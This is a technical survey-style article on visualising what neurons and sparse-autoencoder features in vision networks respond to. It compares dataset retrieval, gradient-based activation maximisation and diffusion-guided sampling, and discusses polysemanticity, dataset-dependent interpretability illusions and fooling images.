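# Visualising what a neuron responds to: dataset retrieval, activation maximisation and generative sampling compared

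## What a feature visualisation shows and what it should be faithful to

A feature visualisation is a picture, or more often a set of pictures, of what one component of a vision network responds to. A vision network passes an image through many layers of arithmetic to produce a label such as "bell pepper", or a list of numbers that other software can use. Training determines what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, so researchers have to work out what they mean afterwards. The most direct way is to look at images that make a particular number large.

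Retrieval searches a dataset for photographs that already activate the neuron strongly. Activation maximisation usually starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that increase the neuron's activation. Generative sampling draws images from a model of realistic pictures, using the activation to guide the sampling.

The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes that experiment and credits activation maximisation to Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces retrieval to a 2014 paper by Zeiler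 and Fergus. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced generator networks to feature visualisation, adjusting the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. A generator used to keep visualisations close to natural images is called a generative prior.

### One unit and three answers

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran activation maximisation on unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The resulting image had a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head, which suggested that the unit responds to dog heads. They then generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curve upwards, so fur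 texture seemed a better description of what the unit responds to.

Retrieval broadly supported that reading. One retrieved photograph showed a spoon, whose texture and colour are similar enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

A generative model steered by the same unit would presumably return convincing photographs of dogs, perhaps with other furry things among them, but the 2017 article has no such images for unit 143 to confirm this. A spoon would turn up only if the model produces spoons of that kind often enough. *DiG-IN* (2023) used a diffusion model to visualise four neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, all of which respond to some sort of water. The generated pictures showed a different type of water for each neuron, and pictures made for one did not strongly activate the other three. Distinctions like this are hard to see in top photographs, because the photographs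 differ from one another in many ways at once. Four neurons are too few to show how often the method succeeds.

### From a grid of responses to one number

The word "unit" has several meanings. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that the literature uses it for either a convolutional channel or a single neuron in a fully connected layer. It can also mean a class output or one of the learned features described below.

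A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces one number at every position. These numbers form a grid called the activation map, and a filter and its map together make up a channel. The layer that Zhou and colleagues studied in DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, has 768 channels, each with a 16 × 16 map. Strictly speaking, a neuron in such a layer is one channel at one position. A fully connected neuron or a class output produces a single number rather than a map.

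All three methods need a single number to rank images by or to push upwards. This is the activation $s(x)$ of the unit on image $x$, and for a channel somebody has to decide how to squeeze 256 numbers into one. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, took the mean over the map. The maximum is another option. Zhou and colleagues mixed the two:

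$$s(x) = 0.3\,\max_{u,v} A(x)_{u,v} + 0.7\,\operatorname{mean}_{u,v} \max(A(x)_{u,v}, 0)$$

where $A(x)_{u,v}$ is the value of the map at position $(u,v)$. They found the mix more stable than the maximum alone, and it helped to suppress repetitive textures.

For the same channel, a visualisation made with the mean tends to favour patterns that fill the frame, while one made with the maximum can end up with a single small patch. Suppose one image produces a value of 20 at a single position and zero everywhere else, while a second image produces 5 at all 256 positions. The first image scores four times as high as the second by the maximum, but the second scores 64 times as high by the mean, because the lone 20 averages out to about 0.08. The mix puts them close together, at about 6.05 and 5.

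### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

A unit can respond to varied images and still be easy to summarise. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face-detecting unit that responds to both human and lion faces, and most people would accept "faces" as a summary. Other units are harder to summarise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a channel that responds most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket.

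A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic. The standard example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper rejects the idea that some subtle property common to cats and cars might explain this, because the optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. The 2017 article had described the same unit as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies, so putting a unit into words takes some judgement even when the pictures are good.

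Why would training produce such a neuron? The explanation that Olah and colleagues favour is superposition: the network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably in order to fit in more features than it has neurons. A layer with 768 channels has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent from most images, the interference between them stays tolerable. Each neuron then takes part in several features, and its top images come out as a jumble. (Superposition and polysemanticity are not the same thing, as the title of the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes plain. Superposition is one proposed cause of the jumble.)

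If that is right, a single neuron is often the wrong thing to visualise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover the underlying directions. From the activations $a$ of a layer at one position it computes

$$z = \text{Top-}k(aW_E + b_E), \qquad \hat a = zW_D + b_D.$$

The first step expands $a$ into a much longer list of numbers, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step reconstructs the original activations as a sum of directions weighted by the numbers that were kept. Training reduces the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$. Because each reconstruction uses only a few directions, each direction tends to represent a single recurring pattern. Such a direction is called an SAE feature. Its coefficient in $z$ serves as the activation, and the coefficients over all positions form a map that is reduced to $s(x)$ as before. Zhou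 and colleagues kept 64 features per position and used a variant called a transcoder whose encoder also takes in neighbouring positions.

They also compared neurons with SAE features, using 100 random units of each kind from DINOv3. They generated four images per unit with their own diffusion-based sampler and had the language model GPT-5.4 score from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. Neurons averaged 2.24 and SAE features 2.90, and 28% of neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of features. This large gap fits the superposition account, but it rests on one automated rater and one image generator. The concept shared by four generated images also may not be what activates the unit on photographs.

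### Natural images and the models that imitate them

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and choosing them at random almost always produces static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The natural image distribution $p$ is a probability distribution over this space that is high for the kinds of picture people often take and close to zero for static. Nobody can write $p$ down, so researchers approximate it with a dataset or a generative model. The approximation depends on which images they choose, so a collection of portraits gives a different version of $p$ from a collection like ImageNet.

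A set of visualisations can also be treated as a sample from some distribution $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ departs from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{x} q(x)\,\bigl(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\bigr)$$

The divergence is the average, over images drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each image's probability under $q$ to its probability under $p$. Suppose that one natural image in a hundred shows a dog, and that $q$ contains only these dog pictures, in their usual proportions. Each picture is then 100 times as probable under $q$ as under $p$, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For a subject that appears in one image in ten thousand, it would be 9.2. If $q$ gives any weight to images that have none under $p$, the divergence is infinite.

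If the divergence were zero, $q$ would equal $p$ and the visualisation would be a random handful of photographs, which would not show what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the $q$ with the smallest divergence that still reaches a given average activation. The solution is a tilted version of $p$ that gives more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly.

One of the two kinds of generative model that recur in this field is the generator network, which turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The generator that *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* introduced to feature visualisation takes a code of 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the pixels in the image. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so the images are more coherent than those made by adjusting each pixel separately. A search over codes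 can only find images that the generator can produce.

During training, developers add known amounts of random noise to photographs, and a diffusion model learns to estimate the originals. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and, over many steps, repeatedly estimates the clean picture and moves to a slightly less noisy version. At each step, a sampler can measure the unit's activation on the current estimate of the clean picture and nudge the image in the direction that increases that activation. Text prompts can also steer many diffusion models.

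### Natural-looking and faithful are different things

Naturalness is how close the images are to $p$, and faithfulness to the unit is how well they show what drives the unit on natural images. The two are easy to confuse because realistic pictures seem trustworthy. The terminology in the literature adds to the confusion. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, use "faithfulness" to mean only high activation.

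A picture can look like a photograph and give the viewer almost no information about the unit. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt rather than an image. It adjusts the prompt so that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, produces a picture that activates chosen neurons of a classifier. Zhou and colleagues tried this on an SAE feature of DINOv3 whose images suggest a wing-like pattern. The best picture looked plausible but reached an activation of only 1.4, where the other methods reached about 15. This was one feature, tested by the developers of a competing method, so it is weak evidence of how often *DEXTER* fails.

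The opposite failure is at least as common. Activation maximisation without constraints usually produces high-frequency noise. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for a classifier's "bell pepper" output, which the network labels a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. Constraints make the images more recognisable, but the activations remain unusual. Borowski and colleagues used a well-regularised method on InceptionV1, and their synthetic images almost always activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs selected from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. When they stopped the optimisation early, at the activation level the photographs reach, the images looked no more natural. They lost colour contrast and hardly resembled anything.

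A similar effect appears in a model of the human brain. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an optimised image that activates the model's face area roughly four times as strongly as a portrait photograph. The comparison uses only one photograph, but the paper reasonably argues that the optimiser has found an input that activates this area more strongly than photographs can, and that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

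That image and the bell-pepper noise are perfectly faithful by the activation-only definition. They may not be by the stricter one, because what drives the unit at ten times its normal range need not drive it within that range. Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to what drives the units in their normal range, while the networks' behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

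Natural images that strongly activate a unit can also mislead. Dataset photographs for unit 240 of mixed4a show animal faces, whereas the optimised image in *Feature Visualization* suggests that the unit responds to snouts. Every animal face in a photograph comes with a snout, so we can't tell from the photographs alone which of the two activates the unit. This is the best argument for synthetic images. Olah and colleagues argue that everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, while dataset examples test how the unit behaves in practice and may reveal a second kind of trigger. A stricter test of faithfulness is whether somebody who has seen the visualisation can predict which new photographs will activate the unit.

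How natural a visualisation should be depends on what one wants to know. An image far outside $p$ is weak evidence of how a network handles ordinary photographs, but it may be exactly the evidence needed by someone worried about unusual or hostile inputs, and a generative prior could hide it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which relies on such a prior, may miss evidence that is unnatural but relevant to the model.

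## Retrieving the dataset images that activate a unit most

Retrieval needs no gradients and produces no new images. A researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, records $s(x)$ for each one and sorts the images so that $s(x_{(1)}) \ge s(x_{(2)}) \ge \dots \ge s(x_{(n)})$. The visualisation is the top of the list:

$$X_k = \{x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}\}$$

Eight to ten images are typical, since somebody has to look at them.

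One pass over the dataset is enough for every unit in the network, because computing one unit's activation on an image means computing most of the others too. For a layer of 768 channels and a dataset of 50,000 images, storing one score per channel per image takes 38.4 million numbers, or about 150 megabytes. Sorting a channel's scores then gives its top images. Storing the full 16 × 16 maps would take 256 times as much space, so it is usually easier to keep only the scores and rerun the network on the top images to see where in each one the unit responded. Scoring SAE features trained later requires another pass over the dataset, unless the layer's full activations were saved.

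### Finding the part of the photograph that matters

The way a channel's map is reduced to one number affects which images are retrieved. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) retrieved photographs for channels of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, using both the sum over the map and its maximum. For one channel, the sum returned maritime scenes, while the maximum returned mostly dog legs with long fur. The channel contributed most to classes such as reef coral, scuba diver and sea snake, so the dog legs look like the misleading set. For another channel, the maximum returned bow ties and neckties, which fit the classes that depend on it, and the sum returned round shapes and orange objects. Few photographs contain several bow ties, so photographs of bow ties score low on a sum.

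It can be hard to see what the retrieved photographs have in common. Each position in a convolutional unit's activation map depends only on a patch of the image, called its receptive field, so one remedy is to crop each photograph to the receptive field of the position where the map peaks. In late layers the receptive field can cover the whole photograph, in which case cropping removes nothing. Achtibat and colleagues go further and trace the activation back through the layers to the pixels that contributed to it. They smooth the resulting heatmap and black out the parts of the photograph where it falls below 40% of its maximum.

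In one example, a photograph of a field of flowers activated a channel because of some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. In another set, the masks picked out the stripes on a bird's breast and the hair-like sparks to the right of a drilling machine, although the eye goes to a red dot on the bird's head and a blue spark on the machine. The researchers admit in a footnote that these more striking details distracted them too.

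These masks depend on the rules used to trace the activation backwards, and different rules can highlight different pixels. A more direct check is to cover part of the photograph and measure the activation again. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with a 90 × 90 pixel square, comparing every position to find where it reduced the activation most and least.

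### Alternatives to the top few images

The images that activate a unit most show only one end of its range. If they all show dogs but images halfway down the ranking show carpets, "dog" is probably the wrong label for the unit. For unit 492 of mixed4a, *Feature Visualization* also shows photographs with the lowest activations and photographs just below and just above zero. Dataset retrieval has an advantage here over activation maximisation, which usually gives one extremely positive example and perhaps one extremely negative one.

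A different approach is to rank images by how much the unit contributed to the network's output. Achtibat and colleagues build this on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of one class and divides it among the neurons of earlier layers. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into neuron $j$ of the next layer, then neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the total $z_j$. It receives the same share of $j$'s relevance:

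$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Their extension, concept relevance propagation, keeps only the relevance of chosen channels during the backward pass, which gives a separate heatmap for each channel. To choose example images, they sort the dataset by the channel's relevance instead of its activation.

The two orders can differ because a later layer may cancel a strong activation. Suppose units 1 and 2 affect the class score only through a neuron that outputs $\max(a_1 - a_2, 0)$. An image with $a_1 = 10$ and $a_2 = 12$ gives an output of 0, so neither unit gets any relevance. An image with $a_1 = 5$ and $a_2 = 1$ gives an output of 4, so unit 1 gets 5/4 of that neuron's relevance and unit 2 gets −1/4. Ranking by activation puts the first image above the second for unit 1, even though unit 1 had no effect on the first image's class score.

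Ranking images by activation and by relevance gives different results for channel 350 in one layer of VGG-16. The photographs that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse texture. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance are alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the most relevant photograph, of an alligator, the channel has 5.1% of its layer's total relevance, the second-highest share. In the most activating photograph, of an ambulance, it has 0.8% and ranks 27th. The channel seems to detect a coarse pattern that the network uses mainly for reptile skin.

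In another version of VGG-16, the photographs that most activate channel 361 contain thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. The photographs ranked highest by relevance mostly contain written characters, many of them watermarks on ImageNet photographs of safes, mops, screws and other objects. The top activations alone would not have shown these watermarks, which someone auditing the classifier would want to know about.

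Still, relevance is a less direct guide than activation to what drives a unit, though a more direct one to how the network uses it. Relevance depends on the class being explained and on the later layers, so the same unit would get different pictures if the layers after it were different. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets. Their user study, with 25 people per method, compared their full method with ordinary heatmaps, so it does not show whether relevance picks better examples than activation.

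### Retrieval and sparse autoencoders

Retrieval remains a standard way to work out what SAE features mean. Zhou and colleagues, who want to replace it, cite two 2025 projects, PatchSAE and USAE, as representative examples of its use. Papers from 2026 still use it, often with a language model to inspect the retrieved images.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronEye*, trained an SAE on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They ran the training set through both networks and recorded every feature's activation at every patch. They dropped features that were active on too few images, then found the images that activated each remaining feature most and the patches in those images where the activation was strongest. An external model wrote a short label for what each feature's patches had in common, and they clustered the features into 64 groups by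 label. The system uses these groups to decide which features to amplify for a given question, so a misleading set of patches can put a feature in the wrong group.

Other researchers use the retrieved images to form a hypothesis and then test it by intervening. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) interpreted features of an aircraft classifier from the image patches that activated them most, then blurred patches and suppressed features to see how the classification changed. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures, but Sharma also reports that some were polysemantic and that the patches gave only a coarse location.

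Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied models that take a question along with the image, which makes a feature's top examples harder to interpret. If those examples all ask which object is to the left of another, the feature might respond to the arrangement of the objects or just to the word "left". The researchers replaced the questions in each candidate feature's top examples with neutral instructions and checked whether the feature still fired. About 60% of the candidates for spatial reasoning passed. The other 40% or so depended on the wording, although their top examples had made them look like spatial features. Removing the strongest of the surviving features lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 6% to 31%, and changed accuracy on general questions by at most 1.5%.

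### Patterns that the dataset lacks

A search can return only what is in the dataset. Suppose that one of Sharma's features responds to tail fins and would respond just as strongly to shark fins. An aircraft dataset has no sharks, so the label "tail fin" would fit every retrieved patch but still be too narrow. The narrow label might not matter for classifying aircraft, but it would matter to anyone who used the network on other pictures.

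Even a broad dataset may contain too few examples of a rare pattern. If a pattern occurs in one natural image in 100,000, a random sample of 50,000 images has a 61% chance of missing it. Finding nine examples to fill a grid would take about 900,000 images on average.

The problem is worse because a search always returns $k$ images, even if none of them activates the unit strongly. If the dataset lacks the unit's preferred pattern, the top images are only the closest available matches, but they may still share something that looks like a meaning. Zhou and colleagues mention weakly activating examples as a weakness of retrieval, and argue that a hard cutoff also favours images that only just pass it. Printing the activation beside each image helps a little, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly other natural images can activate the unit.

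### A different dataset, a different meaning

The best-known evidence that the choice of dataset can change the interpretation comes from a study of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model whose final layer represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

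In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. In a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set looks coherent, so anyone who saw only one would probably have been satisfied with it.

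To find out how common this is, the researchers computed representations of 624,712 sentences from these three sources and a general sample of Wikipedia. Two annotators then looked at each group of ten sentences and noted any pattern the sentences shared. Some groups contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some randomly chosen sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a group came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

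| Kind of group | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were therefore not just imagined, but they did not carry over from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron, though the sample was small, with 25 groups for neurons spread over all four datasets. The result for random directions is in a way more worrying, because it means a coherent set of top examples is not evidence that the neuron is a special direction.

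One direction can show several coherent patterns partly because the datasets occupy different regions of the space. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The model also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and therefore share a topic. The researchers checked this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two matched more closely for groups in which annotators had found a pattern. Some of the effect depended on the annotator, as one found 0.56 patterns per group and another found 1.6.

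The paper does not conclude that directions are meaningless. The researchers also counted how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose steadily in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four, far more than expected by chance. But within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed a steady trend, so most of the trends in one dataset were absent from at least one of the others.

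This may not carry over to vision, because the four text datasets differ greatly in style as well as subject, perhaps more than two collections of photographs usually do. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same illusion in images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a related experiment using Network Dissection, a method that labels a neuron by comparing its activation map with regions that people have marked as "sky", "car" and so on. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly on both ADE20k and Pascal, two labelled datasets, 69 received very different labels depending on which dataset was used.

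Only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels, so most of the disagreement is probably not due to polysemantic neurons, where each dataset brings out a different one of a neuron's meanings. Some of it may come from the labels, because ADE20k and Pascal have different lists of concepts and the method has to choose the closest match from the list it is given. A person looking at the top photographs would not be limited to such a list. The experiment therefore shows that automatic labels for vision neurons depend heavily on the dataset, and makes it likely that human readings of top images do too. Repeating a search on a second, quite different dataset takes little extra work and would catch many of these cases.

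### Eyes, faces and the argument for optimisation

A larger or more varied dataset does not help much when two things nearly always appear together, as faces and snouts do in the photographs for unit 240. Zimmermann and colleagues give a similar example of a unit that might respond to a dog's eye or to its whole face. Cropping helps if the receptive field is smaller than a face, but the receptive field is often not that small in later layers.

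The main case against relying on retrieval alone is that the retrieved images can also contain things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the two. If the eye raises the activation and the rest of the face makes no difference, the gradient pushes the image towards an eye but not towards a face around it.

Besides unit 240, the article shows three other units from the same layer. The top photographs for unit 6 suggest baseballs, while the optimised image suggests stripes. For unit 453 the alternatives are clouds and fluffiness, and for unit 492 they are buildings and sky. The pictures are persuasive, but they are hand-picked. If unit 6 detects stripes, striped objects other than baseballs should also activate it, but the article gives no activations for images of, say, striped shirts.

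The argument also works best for unconstrained optimisation, which mostly produces noise. The article places methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to dataset search. Moving towards dataset search makes the images more realistic but increases the risk of misleading correlations. For example, a generative model trained on photographs may well add a face to the eye because eyes come with faces in its training data. The article notes that even a term that only pushes several images to differ from one another can add irrelevant details such as eyes.

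Zimmermann and colleagues also object that we can learn little about the rest of a function from its maximum. When they asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, synthetic images helped no more than natural ones.

Covering the eye in a dog photograph and measuring the unit's activation again gives causal evidence without any optimisation, although the covered photograph is not a natural image either. This method can only test parts that the photograph contains. An optimiser can produce a pattern found in none of the photographs, but this same freedom lets it produce images unlike any real photograph.

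## Gradient ascent on pixels and why its images look like noise

Activation maximisation needs no dataset, only a trained network and a starting image, which is usually random noise. The network computes $s(x)$ for that image. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find how each weight affects the error, then finds how much $s(x)$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers, one per pixel and colour, form the gradient $\nabla s(x)$. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image gives a new image with a slightly higher activation, and the process repeats:

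$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla s(x)$$

The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers choose the step size $\eta$ by trial and error, and stop after a set number of steps or once the activation reaches a target. The method finds a local peak of $s(x)$, which may not be the highest, so in principle the result depends on the starting image. In practice, different random starts often lead to similar pictures, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey.

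### Choosing what to maximise

If $s(x)$ is a single neuron at one position, the gradient is zero outside its receptive field, so only the pixels inside that field change. Maximising the mean of a channel changes the whole image. Maximising the squared activations of an entire layer gives DeepDream, known for its pictures of clouds and meatballs full of dog faces. Vision transformers have no convolutional channels, but they represent each patch of the image as a list of numbers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats one entry of that list, combined over all patches, as the equivalent of a channel.

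A class output offers a further choice. A classifier first computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose two classes both score 5 and all others are negligible, so each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the rival's score to 0 raises the target's probability to 99.3% without changing the target's own score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit for this reason, and found that maximising the probability gave less distinct pictures. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits, but suggests the reason may be that the softmax is harder to optimise. It reports no improvement from a reformulation that should be easier to optimise, which slightly favours Simonyan and colleagues' explanation.

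Logits have a drawback too. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" as well, sometimes above the hartebeest's, because the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the softmax probability instead favours features that distinguish the hartebeest from other classes.

### Training says little about unnatural images

Plain gradient ascent on an ordinary network mostly produces noise like the bell-pepper image described earlier, whatever the objective. One reason is that training only determines how a network behaves on images like those in its training set.

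Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of two neighbouring pixels, $s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose that the two pixels are equal in every photograph, as neighbouring pixels nearly are. Weights of (1, 1) and weights of (11, −9) then give the same activation on every photograph, because both pairs add up to 2. Gradient ascent gives very different results for the two. Starting from grey, it brightens both pixels equally for (1, 1). For (11, −9) it brightens the first and darkens the second, which is a fine alternating pattern that no photograph contains. Training on photographs would not remove this pattern, because each update changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at its random starting value. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would slowly shrink it.)

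According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can also change the gradients of a standard full-sized classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

Classifiers can be confident about images far from their training data even when those images have not been optimised. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. It labelled 45.3% of these samples as 5 and none as 8. The noise was quite extreme, with about two thirds of its values outside the 0 to 1 range of real MNIST pixels. The problem is not inevitable, though, because a network whose units respond only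 near a particular point in image space made no such errors on the same noise.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions of a very large number of inputs. For a linear unit $s(x) = w \cdot x$, the most effective way to change every pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ is to move each one by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The activation then rises by

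$$s(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) - s(x) = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any pixel stays at $\varepsilon$, but the effect grows with $n$.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and let every weight have size 0.01. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image, the activation rises by 0.03. For a 256 × 256 colour image, it rises by 7.7, and the picture looks unchanged. If each pixel value in the colour image moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the activation would typically change by about 0.017. This is why a little camera noise barely affects the activation, while a change of the same size along the gradient can affect it greatly.

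A pattern that strongly changes a model's output need not look like anything recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that favours the wrong digit raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern they added consists only of the signs of the classifier's weights, and a person looking at it would not guess that it has anything to do with 3s and 7s.

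Researchers dispute how well this explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's scores as they moved an image along the gradient's signs, and the scores followed nearly straight segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the linear pieces along such a path, finds many more than along a random direction, and presents this as a refutation. However, many of those pieces could have nearly equal slopes, so the count alone does not show how badly the linear approximation fails. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises a different difficulty, that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable in this way. High dimension allows small changes to have large effects but doesn't guarantee that they will. The effect also depends on how much of the weight lies in directions in which photographs hardly vary, like the difference between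 the two pixels above.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Some of the noise comes from strided convolutions, which shrink the image as it passes through the network by moving their filters more than one pixel at a time. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, the filter covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. Away from the edges, every even-numbered pixel falls under two positions and every odd-numbered pixel under one. The gradient reaches each pixel through the positions that cover it, so even pixels tend to receive about twice as much gradient as odd ones. In two dimensions the factors multiply, so some pixels receive about four times as much as others nearby.

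*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this effect and the checkerboard pattern it creates. In theory a network could learn weights that balance the overlap exactly, but in practice networks don't. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, adds a less regular pattern because the gradient flows back only to the position that held the maximum. Gradient ascent adds up these uneven gradients over hundreds of steps.

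Shifting the image slightly between steps cancels some of the checkerboard, so the pattern depends partly on how the pixel grid lines up with the filters. The pattern is weak evidence of what the unit detects.

### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that image classifiers, which had recently become good at recognising photographs, could assign high confidence to unrecognisable images. The researchers had hoped to produce recognisable ones. They used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and LeNet, a smaller network for MNIST digits.

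Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm rather than gradient ascent. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, picked one at random and mutated it. The mutated image then replaced the stored image for any class on which it scored higher. One version mutated individual pixels. The other generated each image with a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition.

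For each of the ten digits, pixel mutations took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. On AlexNet, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations of pixel mutations, although 45 classes had images above 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

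The researchers also ran gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the average ImageNet image plus slight noise. The network's confidence reached 99.99%, but the images were mostly unrecognisable. A softmax probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so this confidence does not show that the target classes scored higher than they do on photographs.

Viewers who knew the label could often see its connection to the pattern in many of the evolved images. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange and blue. A second AlexNet that differed only in its random initial weights gave the same label to about 64% of the regular patterns, compared with 0.1% by chance. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), agreement was about 20%. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered confidence slightly, so extra copies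 add to confidence even where no real object would have them.

However, some of the structure comes from the search method. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that a single gradient step from random noise made the classifier output a chosen class in 75.3% of attempts on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting images still looked like noise, so they concluded that the geometric designs reflect the evolutionary algorithm and that other kinds of images can also fool a classifier.

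Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only has to divide image space between the classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that starfish photographs occupy. Retraining AlexNet with an additional class for the fooling images reduced its median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had learned to recognise the style of the fooling images, and 15 rounds of the same retraining did not stop new images from fooling LeNet.

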